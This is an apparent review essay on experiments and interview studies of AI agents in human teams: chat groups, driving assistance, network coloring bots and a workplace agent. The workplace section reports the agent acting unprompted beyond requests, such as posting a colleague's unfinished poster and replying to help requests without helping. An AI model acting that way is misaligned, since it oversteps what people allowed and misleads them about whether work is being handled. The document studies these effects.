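Ben's overall responsivity averages such scores across his teammates. Ana's social impact averages her teammates' scores for responding to her, so it is high when their later messages resemble hers. Newness is the share of a message's content that no earlier message covered. Participation is a member's share of the messages minus an equal share. In a group of three, someone who sends 40% of the messages scores 0.40 − 0.33 = 0.07.

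Overlap in meaning between messages is only a rough measure of whether people are listening. A reply like "Good point" scores low because it has little in common with the message it answers, while repeating a teammate's idea scores high even if the speaker hasn't thought about it.

### Less response between students

The AI had the highest participation score in all 16 of its groups. In 14 of them, its messages resembled its own earlier messages at least as much as any student's messages resembled that student's earlier ones. It contributed less new information than the students and conveyed less meaning for the length of its messages.

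The students' average scores were:

| | Groups with an AI | All-student groups |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

Responsivity and social impact were both about a third lower in groups with an AI than in all-student groups. These drops are closer to one finding than two, because whenever Ben responds to Ana, his responsivity and her social impact both rise. The students' messages contained about as much new information as those in all-student groups, so they don't seem to have run out of ideas. They apparently didn't ignore the AI either, since its social impact was not detectably different from theirs.

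Belonging combines feeling valued, accepted and connected. Because the researchers tested many outcomes, they used a stricter threshold for statistical significance, and the belonging result falls right on it. Students in the AI groups also felt less strongly that members had equal voice and influence, and this difference was clearly significant. They may simply have been describing the conversation accurately, because one member did talk more than the others.

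Students felt less valued in groups where the AI had a larger share of the conversation (r = −0.52). With only 16 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.81. As Graffius points out, the researchers did not vary how much the AI talked. Feeling ignored could therefore be the cause rather than the effect, since students who feel ignored may write less, which would increase the AI's share.

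SmarterArticles treats the students' lower participation as a sign that the AI crowded them out. But if this refers to the participation score described above, it doesn't show crowding out, because the scores within a group add up to zero. Whenever the AI scores above the group average, the students' average score must be below the group average. The number of messages each student sent would be better evidence.

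### Two students or three

The groups with an AI had two students and the others had three. A student in an AI group had only one peer who could make them feel accepted, so they might have felt less belonging even if the AI had been silent. Studying groups of two students without an AI, or three students with one, would help test this explanation.

The researchers found no sign that the gap grew or shrank during the conversation, and conclude that the social harm "appears immediate rather than emergent." But a difference in group size would also be present from the first minute, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

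An earlier experiment from the same laboratory suggests that group size does not fully explain the effect, but it also makes the effect look less general. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 groups of two students and one AI with 37 groups of three students. The groups ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a cold wilderness. The AI, which ran on GPT-4, sent about 40% of the messages in its groups. Its messages averaged about 31 words and the students' about eight, so it wrote roughly 70% of the words.

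This AI was also repetitive, scoring 0.45 on newness against its teammates' 0.58. Yet the students' responsivity did not fall. It averaged 0.092 with an AI and 0.080 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. If having only two students in a group automatically lowered the responsivity score, it should have done so here too.

The task may explain why the results differ. People ranking items keep mentioning the same 15 things, which makes their messages similar, whereas an argument about a reckless climber can go in many directions. In the ranking task, students also treated the wordy AI as a "secretary" and asked it to repeat the list or put it in order. It was worse at picking up social signals. When one student wrote "fire" to praise the group's work, the AI explained that fire can't burn on the moon.

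Lower similarity between people's messages isn't necessarily bad. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that the average similarity between people's posts in online discussions fell from 0.40 to about 0.30 when AI agents took part, and interprets this as people expressing a wider range of ideas. Most of the participants' ratings of the experience did not differ significantly. The paper's measure compares all human posts with each other, while responsivity compares messages only with a teammate's earlier ones. Still, a drop in responsivity could also mean either that people are listening less or that they are exploring more ideas. The survey results make it more plausible that people were listening less in the mountain rescue, but they are also the results that a difference in group size could most easily explain.

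An agent that speaks less might avoid the problem. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which groups discussed their picks for a fantasy baseball contest. Some groups had an AI agent that provided information only when asked. Their members contributed more evenly than members of groups without an agent (p = 0.039).

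### Were the decisions worse?

It is unclear whether the AI made the groups' decisions worse. The mountain rescue has no agreed right answer, and Graffius notes that the study had no strong measure of decision quality. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that an AI teammate can change the moral decisions a group reaches, but a different decision may be just as good. A less comfortable discussion can even lead to better answers, as it did when Yan and colleagues added a contrarian agent to the survival task.

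The study also did not establish that the AI was good at the task. A test equivalent to the solo rounds in the Mario experiment would have the AI write a decision and justification alone, then have judges compare its work with students' without knowing who wrote each. Without such a test, the experiment shows at most that a talkative AI can harm a group socially, and it doesn't show whether a highly skilled one would. A small model limited to 50 tokens per message is also a poor guide to current systems, which can develop an argument more fully and may be better at holding back when told to.

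### Words and attention that carry over

An AI can still influence how people talk after they stop using it. The first of two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested this by having 97 people answer five customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. Participants were randomly assigned a version that wrote either warmly, with words such as "sorry" and "frustrating", or formally, with words such as "regarding" and "investigation". Each person then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer, who asked how a customer service team should handle complaints and did not know which version the person had used.

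People would repeat some of the AI's words anyway, because both conversations were about complaints. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared each remark with the words the speaker's own AI had used and with those a random person in the other group had seen. Remarks contained an average of 3.00 words from the speaker's own AI and 2.79 from the other person's (p = 0.02), a difference of about one word in every five remarks.

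Some of this may be learning rather than imitation. Someone who has watched an AI apologise to customers may decide that apologising works, and would find it hard to explain that strategy without words like "sorry". However, participants also wrote down the strategies they thought a team should use, and their answers after the task did not differ detectably between the two groups (p = 0.44).

In the second experiment, twenty teams of three or four people had 40 minutes on a video call to work out the hidden rules behind the curses on a set of treasure chests. Every five to seven minutes, an "AI Puzzle Master" gave them a clue in either a human-sounding or a robotic voice. The clues were either helpful or unhelpful (irrelevant or false). All the clues were recordings, so the experiment tested how people react to messages they believe come from an AI, without any real interaction.

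One team called the gems in the puzzle "diamonds" seven times in the first 15 minutes. Then the AI gave an unhelpful clue about something else that included the word "gems". The team mentioned the gems eight more times before the next clue, and called them "gems" every time.

A team might change its vocabulary without any influence from the AI. To allow for this, Riedl and colleagues compared changes in the words for an object the AI had just mentioned with changes in the words for objects it had not. Their estimates imply the following changes in the use of the AI's terms for the main parts of the puzzle, in percentage points:

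| | Human-sounding voice | Robotic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful clues | +15 | +6 |
| Unhelpful clues | +11 | −1 |

Helpful clues had more influence on vocabulary in both columns, but the overall difference between helpful and unhelpful clues was not statistically significant. For less important objects, teams instead adopted more of the unhelpful AI's terms. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people resisted a bad AI on central matters but accepted its words for minor ones. However, this comparison covers only two objects, the gems and the symbols, and the AI never mentioned the symbols, so the finding depends mainly on the word "gems".

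The effect on attention was clearer. Teams talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned (p < 0.001), even when the AI was unhelpful. This can waste a team's time. The team that stopped saying "diamonds" also turned to a curse it had not been discussing, and got confused when its members could not find the pattern in the clue. When one member later suspected that the clues were misleading, another replied, "We have to trust the Puzzle Master." The team did not solve the puzzle, but most other teams didn't either.

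Participants trusted the unhelpful AI less than the helpful one, and 77% of all participants did not consider the AI part of their team. An agent can apparently direct a team's attention without earning the team's trust, which could also matter when a company adds an agent to a team's chat channel. This influence may not be specific to AI, since Riedl and colleagues accept that a written instruction sheet would probably have similar effects.

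The AI's quality also affected how united the teams were, in a direction that depended on its voice. When an unhelpful AI sounded human, team members agreed least about their strategy and rarely said "we". When it sounded robotic, they agreed most and seemed the most united, perhaps because people find it easier to unite against a robotic outsider.

This result is fragile because only five teams heard each combination of voice and clues. Riedl and colleagues also added up the pronouns across teams, so one talkative team could have changed the pattern. Every team had an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether having one made teams more or less united.

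### Five weeks with the same agent

People might get used to a talkative AI, or learn to work around it, given more than one short session. In *Out of sync*, Nixon and colleagues studied 17 student teams over five weekly sessions, each with about ten minutes of chat. Every team worked with an agent called Alex Ivy. A program decided when the agent should speak and limited it to about 30% of the messages. An equal share in a team of three students and an agent would be 25%, so Alex Ivy was not especially dominant.

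Nine teams had a version of the AI that challenged quick agreement and raised perspectives the group had missed. The other eight had a supportive version that invited quiet members to contribute and acknowledged ideas others had overlooked. It was not supposed to suggest solutions or judge ideas. The students knew they were working with an AI and rated its helpfulness after each session.

Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some described it as an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But teams with the supportive agent came to view their own teamwork more favorably. After the first session, they gave lower ratings than the other teams for how well they combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. By the last session, they gave higher ones (p = 0.015). The language of their spoken reflections also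 became more positive relative to that of the other teams.

The supportive agent may have gradually helped students include one another. Or the students may have bonded over finding it annoying, much as Riedl and colleagues' teams seemed to unite against the robotic voice. Teams that rated the agent as less helpful improved more (r = 0.64), which fits the second explanation. But teams with the supportive agent both rated it lower and improved more, so with 17 teams it is hard to separate the effect of disliking an agent from the effect of its role.

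Nixon and colleagues revised both versions of the agent after the first session, partly to address complaints that it contributed little. The supportive teams' low starting point therefore reflects an earlier version, and some of the improvement may have come from the revision. The researchers also excluded the third session because of a technical problem.

Students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more (p = 0.0005). Their trust in AI before the study did not predict these ratings. Nixon and colleagues describe the students as calibrating their judgments to the agent's behaviour. However, the amount an agent writes is a poor measure of how much it helps, so this isn't good evidence of calibrated trust in Lee and See's sense. In the mountain rescue, by contrast, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation. People may find a talkative agent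 useful and still feel that it leaves them less room to contribute.

The five-week study had no teams without an agent, so it cannot show whether the social harm in the mountain rescue would fade. Students who learn to work well together despite an unhelpful agent might have done so sooner without it. Following all-student teams over the same five weeks would help test this, and removing the agent from the other teams at the end would show whether any improvement depended on it.

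## Driving assistance that weakened give and take between drivers

An AI can also change how people treat each other without saying anything, by taking over a decision they would otherwise settle between themselves. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested this with remote-controlled cars in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. Automatic steering reduced crashes and raised drivers' earnings, but no pair that relied on it alone took turns giving way.

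The assistance followed a fixed rule based on distance, so it was much simpler than a self-driving car and closer to a tool than a teammate. But it acted on its own when the two drivers most needed to coordinate.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road. Driving the whole way without an obstacle is worth b, and swerving off the road costs c, which is less than b. If both go straight, they crash and get nothing. Your payoffs are:

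| | Partner goes straight | Partner swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0 | b |
| You swerve | b − c | b − c |

Suppose b is 10 and c is 4. If your partner goes straight, you do better to swerve and get 6 instead of 0. If your partner swerves, you do better to go straight and get 10 instead of 6. In a single meeting, neither of you knows what the other will do.

People who meet repeatedly can take turns giving way. Each then gets 10 in one round and 6 in the next, averaging 8, or b − c/2. If both always swerve, each gets only 6 per round. But someone has to give way first, with no guarantee that the other will do the same next time.

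### Robot cars on a shared road

Shirado and colleagues recruited 300 people online and paired them up. Each person drove a small robot car through a model landscape, watching through a camera on the car, while their partner drove towards them on the same road. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds. In each round, a driver's bonus started at $1.50 and shrank until they reached the goal. Drivers who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got no bonus for that round.

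The main experiment included 240 of these people and compared four kinds of car. Both drivers in a pair always had the same kind:

- with no assistance, drivers received only a warning when they got close to each other;
- with automatic braking, the car also stopped once, and the driver then had to decide what to do;
- with automatic steering, the car swerved off the road at the last moment if the driver had not;
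- the fourth kind of car had both systems.

Half of the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" This made eight combinations, with 15 pairs in each.

| | Rounds with turn-taking, no messages | Rounds with turn-taking, messages available | How often drivers used messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
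| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

Without messages or assistance, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds, and the cars crashed in 10.7%. Automatic steering reduced crashes (p = 0.005), but it also reduced how often a driver gave way, to 4.7% of rounds. Automatic braking increased how often a driver gave way, to 48.6% of rounds (p = 0.013), and had no detectable effect on crashes. Turn-taking also increased with automatic braking, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.169).

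### Why braking and steering differ

To take turns, one driver has to give way early enough for the other to notice and go ahead, and the other has to return the favour in a later round. Automatic braking slowed the cars, which gave drivers more time to give way and to notice when the other did, but one of them still had to yield. Messages mainly helped drivers return the favour.

With automatic steering, two drivers who both go straight no longer crash. Each gets b − c\*, where c\* is the penalty for the time lost when the car swerves by itself. If c\* is no larger than c, going straight is at least as good as swerving, whatever the partner does.

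If c\* is 3, a driver who gives way to someone going straight gets 6, but would get 7 by going straight too. Without assistance, going straight too would have earned 0, so giving way was in the driver's own interest. With assistance, a driver who gives way accepts a lower payoff to benefit the other. Drivers with automatic steering also approached each other faster, so when one did swerve early, it was often too late for the other to benefit. Many messages also arrived too late, after the cars had already passed each other.

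Shirado and colleagues argue that this turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players end up worse off by looking after themselves. But whether drivers lose anything by not taking turns depends on the size of c\*:

taking turns: b − c/2

both going straight with automatic steering: b − c\*

With c\* at 3, taking turns is worth 8 and going straight is worth 7, so drivers who go straight are missing out. With c\* at 1, going straight is worth 9, so they have no reason to take turns. The experiment looks more like the second case, because drivers with automatic steering earned more than even the drivers in other conditions who successfully took turns.

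The cars with both systems help test whether payoffs alone explain how drivers behaved. These cars stopped and then crawled off the road, so c\* was larger than c and taking turns gave the highest payoff. Drivers still took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that the assistance also weakened drivers' sense that they had a problem to solve together.

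Another possibility is that drivers had less to gain from giving way. If c\* is 5, giving way to someone who goes straight gains a driver only 1 point, compared with 6 without assistance. However, drivers with assistance often gave way, about as much as those without it. They didn't return the favour, which fits the researchers' explanation better.

### Real and virtual cars

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared robot cars with virtual ones. The study involved 240 people in 120 pairs, with or without automatic steering and with or without messages. Without automatic steering, the results were:

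| | Rounds with turn-taking | Rounds with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual cars, no messages | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Virtual cars, messages | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Real cars, no messages | 4.7% | 11.3% |
| Real cars, messages | 24.7% | 10.7% |

Messages increased turn-taking much more when people knew that the cars were real. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any of the four conditions.

The assistance improved performance. For example, it raised average earnings over the ten rounds from about $5.12 to $6.35 in virtual cars without messages. People with automatic steering were more satisfied with their own driving (p = 0.010), but not detectably more satisfied with their partner or car.

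Automatic steering raised the share of driving classed as purely self-interested from 13.6% to 79.3% in the first study and from 19.4% to 66.6% in the second. The researchers calculated these shares from how much each driver's path helped or delayed the other, and gave drivers no credit for helping when the car swerved by itself. A driver who left the swerving to the car therefore counted as self-interested almost by definition.

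In the first study, drivers left the swerving to the car 88.3% of the time without messages and 71.0% with them. The rates of self-interested driving were nearly the same, at 88.0% and 70.7%, so this measure seems to reflect how often people used the assistance more than what they cared about.

The participants' comments are more direct evidence of a change in attitude. One driver with automatic steering wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver or how they performed." Drivers of real cars without automatic steering used "we" more often, as in "We took turns staying on the road."

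### When losing a norm is a harm

Shirado's lecture slides, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (2025), describe the result as people with no willingness to coordinate who still coordinate successfully with the help of their cars. This is not obviously bad. Traffic lights also spare drivers from working out who goes first, and few people miss having to do so. If the drivers are safer, faster and better paid, the loss of turn-taking counts as a harm only if it has some other bad effect.

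Weakening give and take may itself be a loss if people value it for its own sake. In the first study, drivers who could send messages earned an average of $0.654 a round with automatic steering and $0.558 without assistance. Shirado and colleagues describe the gap as a 14.7% "surcharge" that unassisted drivers paid for the opportunity to reciprocate. But the researchers assigned the cars at random, so these drivers did not choose to pay it. Letting people choose between the two cars would show how much they value the opportunity. Drivers were more satisfied with partners who gave way, but automatic steering did not detectably change their average satisfaction with partners.

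Drivers may also need a norm of give and take when the assistance is unavailable. In a supplementary experiment with 60 people, half of the pairs lost automatic steering after the fifth round. Afterwards, they did not give way significantly more often than expected had the assistance stayed on (p = 0.826). Pairs that gained automatic steering halfway through quickly stopped giving way.

Shirado and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect of the assistance. However, the pairs that lost it had never had a chance to develop a habit of taking turns, and may have needed more time. Comparing their last five rounds with the first five rounds of pairs that never had assistance would help separate these explanations. With only 15 pairs and five rounds, the experiment could also have missed a gradual recovery.

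The benefits could also be unequal if only one driver has the assistance, a case neither study tested. Suppose your car swerves by itself to avoid crashes and your partner knows this. Your partner can then go straight every time and get b, while you always give way and get b − c\*. This would matter less on an ordinary road, where drivers usually can't tell what assistance an approaching car has.

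*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* points out that the researchers would have missed the effect on reciprocity if they had measured only immediate performance. How much this effect matters outside the laboratory is uncertain, because strangers in traffic rarely meet ten times in a row and may not often face a game of chicken. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) classified about 4% of the observed situations as social dilemmas for the car changing lanes and 11% for the other car, and few of these were games of chicken. But the study covered only successful lane changes, so it left out cases in which the other driver refused to yield.

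Designers may be able to build agents that follow norms of giving way. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,456 encounters in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle. Encounters went well when the outcome was clear early, when one side claimed priority while the other yielded, and when both respected who had the advantage. When paired with people, an agent that followed these principles scored nearly four times as much as a baseline agent and 43% more than human pairs.

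This shows that an agent can be good at giving way. But the researchers deliberately limited the effects of repeated play, so we can't conclude that people would keep returning favours. The agent also controlled only one of the two sides, whereas automatic steering took a decision away from both drivers.

### Bots that helped by choosing at random

An agent can also improve coordination between people by making choices that look wrong. In Shirado and Christakis (2017), *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, 4,000 people played a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours and could see only the colours of their direct neighbours. Each group had five minutes to make sure no neighbours had the same colour, and its members earned more the sooner they succeeded.

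All-human groups often got stuck with a conflict even though every player was making the best choice they could see. *Random Choices can Facilitate the Solving of Collective Network Coloring Problems* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) gives a small example with six players and two colours. Two of the players, here called Ann and Ben, are neighbours, and each has two other neighbours who are connected to nobody else. Ann and Ben are both blue, and the other four are red.

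The only conflict is between Ann and Ben. If Ann switches to red, she will clash with two neighbours instead of one, so she stays blue. Ben stays blue for the same reason, and the others have no conflicts to fix. A random choice can free them:

1. Ann switches to red anyway, which raises the number of conflicts from one to two.
2. One of her outer neighbours switches to blue before Ann changes back. Red is now Ann's best choice.
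3. Her other outer neighbour also switches to blue, and no conflicts remain.

Jones and colleagues calculated that six players who start with random colours and always minimise their own conflicts have a 29/120 chance, or about 24%, of getting stuck. By their formula, this falls to about 9% if each player has a 15% chance of being someone who sometimes chooses at random.

Shirado and Christakis replaced three people in a network with bots that usually chose the colour least common among their neighbours. Some bots always did this, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. They also varied whether the bots were placed in positions with many neighbours, in positions with few, or at random.

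Groups with 10% random bots in the best-connected positions solved 17 of 20 games (85%), compared with 20 of 30 (67%) for all-human groups. Their median time was 103 seconds instead of 232 (p = 0.015). None of the other eight combinations differed significantly from the all-human groups. The bots in the best-connected positions had the following effects:

| Random choices | Conflicts | Time stuck in conflicts that no single player could fix |
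|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fewer | Longer |
| 10% | Fewer | Shorter |
| 30% | More | Shorter |

The bots that never chose at random were the most correct by the local standard, but they made the people around them less willing to try a colour that looked wrong. The bots that chose at random 10% of the time made well-connected people more willing to do so and people at the edges of the network less willing. This helped resolve conflicts even between people who had no bot as a neighbour.

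One significant result out of nine comparisons would be weak evidence by itself, but an overall test found differences between the groups (p = 0.024). All-human groups also did best when their best-connected members made a moderate number of choices that looked wrong.

The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours, so the most useful bots were not the best liked. In a further test with 340 people, telling them which players were bots made no detectable difference to how quickly groups finished.

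The right amount of randomness depends on the problem. The bots helped most when a network had few possible solutions, and in simulations by Jones and colleagues, one way of adding randomness was a hindrance in densely connected networks. Mistakes also did little harm in this game because a player could undo a bad colour within seconds, whereas a car that swerved at random 10% of the time would be dangerous.

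## An AI agent placed in company teams

Automatic steering took over a single decision between two strangers, whereas an agent in a workplace can step into many decisions among people who already have their own ways of working together. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company and often acted unprompted. Some people found it extremely useful, but it also shared unfinished work, interrupted discussions and made it look as though someone was dealing with a request when nobody was.

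The evidence comes from interviews. Qadri and colleagues did not measure trust or team performance, so the effects on both are participants' own accounts.

### What the agent could do

Team Agent had its own account, and teams could give it access to chats, documents and code much as they would a new colleague. People could ask it to file a bug report, find a time for a meeting or summarise a discussion they had missed.

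It could also do such things unprompted. It filed bug reports based on what people said in chat, scheduled meetings it thought they needed and turned brainstorming sessions into project documents. It could warn a team that a project was departing from earlier design decisions, or privately tell someone that their tone was unhelpful. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and sociable, and it could react to messages with emojis.

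Everyone on a team signed a consent form before the agent joined. An administrator then chose which folders it could open and whom it could message privately. Anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message or document to stop the agent from reading it.

Over five months, people and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 messages, of which the agent wrote over 11,000, or about one in four. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven interviewees were software engineers, and the rest were research scientists and managers. Four had used the agent for five months, and eight had used it for a month or less.

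The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, but separate researchers at the same company ran the interviews, and the developers saw only the findings and anonymous quotes.

### The unfinished poster

One participant was working on a poster saved in the team's shared folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted a link to the poster.

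The unwritten rule here is that people decide for themselves when to show unfinished work. The agent's permission to open the file didn't include permission to share it. The agent also missed that someone who can't wait to show you a poster is telling you that you can't see it yet. A week later, the same link might have been helpful.

Access settings could not easily have prevented this. The poster was in a team folder, so colleagues could probably have opened it, but they left it alone because nobody had invited them to look. The participant could have tagged the file #NoAgent, but would have needed to anticipate what the agent would do.

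Qadri and colleagues don't report whether this participant trusted the agent less afterwards. Other participants were already cautious about what it might reveal. Some moved sensitive conversations about hiring to chats the agent couldn't see, which protected the information but also kept the agent from helping.

To protect privacy, the developers strictly barred the agent from using anything in a group chat that it had learned in a private conversation. One participant compared the agent to a good program manager, who may learn something in private and act on it without telling the team where it came from. The agent couldn't do this because the rule blocked it from using the information at all. Another participant pointed out that even engineers sometimes struggle to judge what to share widely.

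### A reply that looked like help

The same participant said that when the agent replied to a group thread in which someone needed help, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and said nothing, even though the agent was "not helping me at all."

The participant called this a "bystander effect", after the finding in psychology that people are less likely to help when others are present. In many team chats, replying to a request means taking some responsibility for it. An emoji reaction can mean the same thing, and another participant complained that the agent's reactions made it harder to tell whether someone had handled something. Hanabi players had a similar problem with an AI's hints.

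The agent seems not to have understood what its reply would signal or when to send it. If it had waited an hour, a colleague might have answered first. It also didn't make clear that the request was still open, which is part of what Klein and colleagues' Basic Compact requires of a team member who can't do its part.

A hypothetical example shows how costly a false signal can be. Suppose ten colleagues see a request, and each has a 20% chance of helping, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them helps is

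1 − (1 − 0.20)¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If the agent's reply lowers each person's chance of helping to 5%, the chance that at least one of them helps falls from 89% to about 40%. The agent would then have to solve about 82% of requests by itself to keep the overall chance of getting help at 89%. An agent that solved half of them would look useful in its own statistics, but people who asked for help would get it only 70% of the time.

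The participant no longer expected the agent's replies to help. The colleagues' silence doesn't show that they trusted the agent, because they may not have noticed who had replied. They relied on a signal that used to be accurate. This could also harm trust between people, since someone whose requests keep going unanswered may conclude that their colleagues don't care. Qadri et al. don't report that this happened, but it would be easy to miss if nobody connected the silence with the agent.

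### When acting unprompted helped

Other participants described similar misunderstandings:

| What the agent did | Unwritten rule | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Filled documents with comments about differences between versions | Old drafts don't need to match the latest one | Knowledge of which documents were current |
| Tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports | Bugs go to the people who fix them | Knowledge of who does what |
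| Suggested a meeting during a lively discussion | Disagreement can be part of the work | A sense of when to stay out |
| Privately criticised the tone of a sarcastic joke | Colleagues don't take every joke literally | Familiarity with the team's humour |

These mistakes created work for other people. Developers arrived one morning to a stream of notifications about the agent's comments and lost time checking problems that weren't there. Avoiding an unwanted meeting also takes some effort, because someone has to turn down a colleague who may not have wanted to meet either.

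But the person who described that morning also called the agent a "lifesaver". In another team, a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document. The agent found one that a participant had posted a month earlier and that was now buried under newer messages. The leads approved it. The agent helped by bringing a colleague's existing work to their attention.

In that case someone had asked for help, but some of the agent's unprompted actions were useful too. The agent found a software problem using an approach that one participant thought no human would have tried. It told another participant that their work had drifted from the team's plan. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread.

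One participant appreciated the agent's suggestion to turn a long exchange into a meeting, but another resented a similar suggestion because the discussion was going well. The agent could apparently detect that a conversation was long, but not whether it was productive.

Some people also became less open around the agent. After it criticised people's tone, one participant felt they had to be "super positive all the time". Another suspected that their team was using its chat less. These are participants' impressions of spillover, whereas the researchers who studied student groups measured changes in conversation directly.

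### Why uneven ability makes trust hard to calibrate

One participant found it confusing that the agent could be great at debugging and still get "all the social norms wrong". A human colleague who does excellent work in one area usually has at least basic competence in related ones, so teammates can misjudge the agent if they assess it as they would a person.

Suppose half of your colleagues succeed at 90% of everything they do, and the other half succeed at 50%. You would expect a new colleague you know nothing about to succeed 70% of the time. If that person then fixes five bugs in a row, they are very probably one of the stronger colleagues, and you would expect them to have about an 88% chance of succeeding at their next task, whatever it is.

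Now suppose an agent is equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 50% on each type of task, but its skill at one type is independent of its skill at another. After it fixes five bugs, you can expect it to fix the next one 88% of the time. But you can still expect it to judge correctly when to share a document only 70% of the time. If you treat the agent like a person, you will trust it too much with documents.

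Distrust can spread in the same way. One participant began ignoring Team Agent early after learning "not to trust it", and so may have missed out on things it did well. The specific trust that Lee and See describe requires a separate track record for each kind of task. Some kinds, such as handling confidential information, may come up rarely, and mistakes in them may be serious.

It was also hard to tell what the agent had learned. One participant asked it to respond less and it agreed, but they couldn't see where it had stored the instruction or how long the agent would follow it. Another had trouble working out how best to communicate with it. When people can't see whether a correction has changed an agent, they don't know whether to expect the same mistakes again.

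### Autonomy in steps, visible marking and consent

Qadri and colleagues recommend that an agent start with little autonomy and gain more as it proves itself. Some teams had already tried something similar. One treated the agent like a new employee and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where people could easily correct mistakes. One participant felt that the agent should handle requests reliably before it starts acting unprompted.

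The agent's uneven ability complicates this proposal. A junior engineer who does well on easy tasks is probably ready for slightly harder ones, but an agent that writes excellent summaries may still send them at the wrong time. A team would need to extend the agent's autonomy separately for each type of action. For example, it could let the agent file bug reports without asking but require it to check with the author before sharing a file. Tight limits also have a drawback, because the agent might never have found that obscure software problem if it had waited for instructions.

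They also propose that software visibly mark actions an AI has started and make them easy to undo. The marks might reduce the false impression that a colleague is helping. But the agent already had its own account, so a label that only identifies it as an AI may add little. A label such as "no person has answered yet" would address the problem more directly. Undoing an action would help with the unwanted comments but not much with the poster, since colleagues may already have seen it.

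The third proposal is that each team, not senior management, should decide whether to adopt an agent. One participant who felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us" resented its unprompted behaviour, while people who felt involved in the experiment were more patient with its mistakes. However, liking the agent could also have made people more likely to feel that they had chosen it.

Formal consent was not enough. Everyone had signed an agreement, and the agent needed permission to send private messages, yet one participant could not remember anyone on the team accepting them. A team may need to agree on specific behaviours and revisit that agreement once people know what the agent is like.

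The study tests none of these proposals. Testing them would require comparing teams given a fully autonomous agent with teams that extend its autonomy gradually, or comparing marked and unmarked replies.

### What the interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to discover unwritten rules because a computer log can make breaking one look like a success. A log of the poster incident would show that someone mentioned a file and the agent found it within seconds. Only the person who made the poster could explain what was wrong. A log of the help request would likewise show a quick reply but not the problem with it.

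The participants' accounts don't reliably show how often something happens. The researchers deliberately chose people with positive and negative attitudes, so the balance of opinions among the 17 participants is weak evidence of opinion across the company. Both main incidents came from one person. People may also remember an embarrassing mistake more easily than dozens of useful summaries.

The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the agent made teams more or less productive overall. Each participant gave only one interview, so the study didn't track how people's views changed and could easily miss a reversal like the one Nixon and colleagues found by surveying student teams every week.

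The company's chat records could help answer some of these questions. Researchers could have the agent reply immediately to a random half of help requests and wait an hour before replying to the rest. If the bystander effect is common, people should answer fewer of the requests that get an immediate reply, and more of those requests should remain unsolved.

### A simulated team that loses its shared knowledge

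Some harms may develop too slowly for a five-month study to detect. Patrick Figge, Edward Anderson and Kyle Lewis explored one of them in a computer simulation published in 2026. According to *AI*, a summary by the McCombs School of Business at the University of Texas, under typical assumptions AI initially raised a simulated team's productivity to 12.5 times its starting level. Productivity began to fall after six months, and three years later it was only three times the starting level.

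These numbers come from a simulation, not from real teams. The researchers drew on earlier work with software engineering teams to model how individual, collective and AI knowledge affect one another over five years.

Collective knowledge includes a shared understanding of the project and of who knows what. Researchers call a group's system for storing and sharing such knowledge a transactive memory system. If you know Priya understands the payment software, you can ask her about it without understanding it yourself, but you need to know enough about her work to ask a useful question.

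Anderson, in *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, describes two ways in which AI erodes this knowledge in the model:

- people specialise so quickly that they stop understanding one another's work or knowing who knows what;
- AI takes over tasks that used to build and maintain shared knowledge.

According to McCombs School of Business, the trouble with collective knowledge started after five weeks, when teams apparently began to forget it faster than they gained it. Productivity kept rising for months afterwards. A much simpler calculation than the one in the simulation shows how this is possible. Suppose

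team productivity = individual skill × collective knowledge

and both start at 1. If AI raises individual skill to 5 while collective knowledge falls to 0.8, productivity rises to 4. If skill then stays at 5 and collective knowledge drops to 0.3, productivity falls to 1.5. A manager who looked only at output would see a great success in the first stage, although the cause of the later decline was already present.

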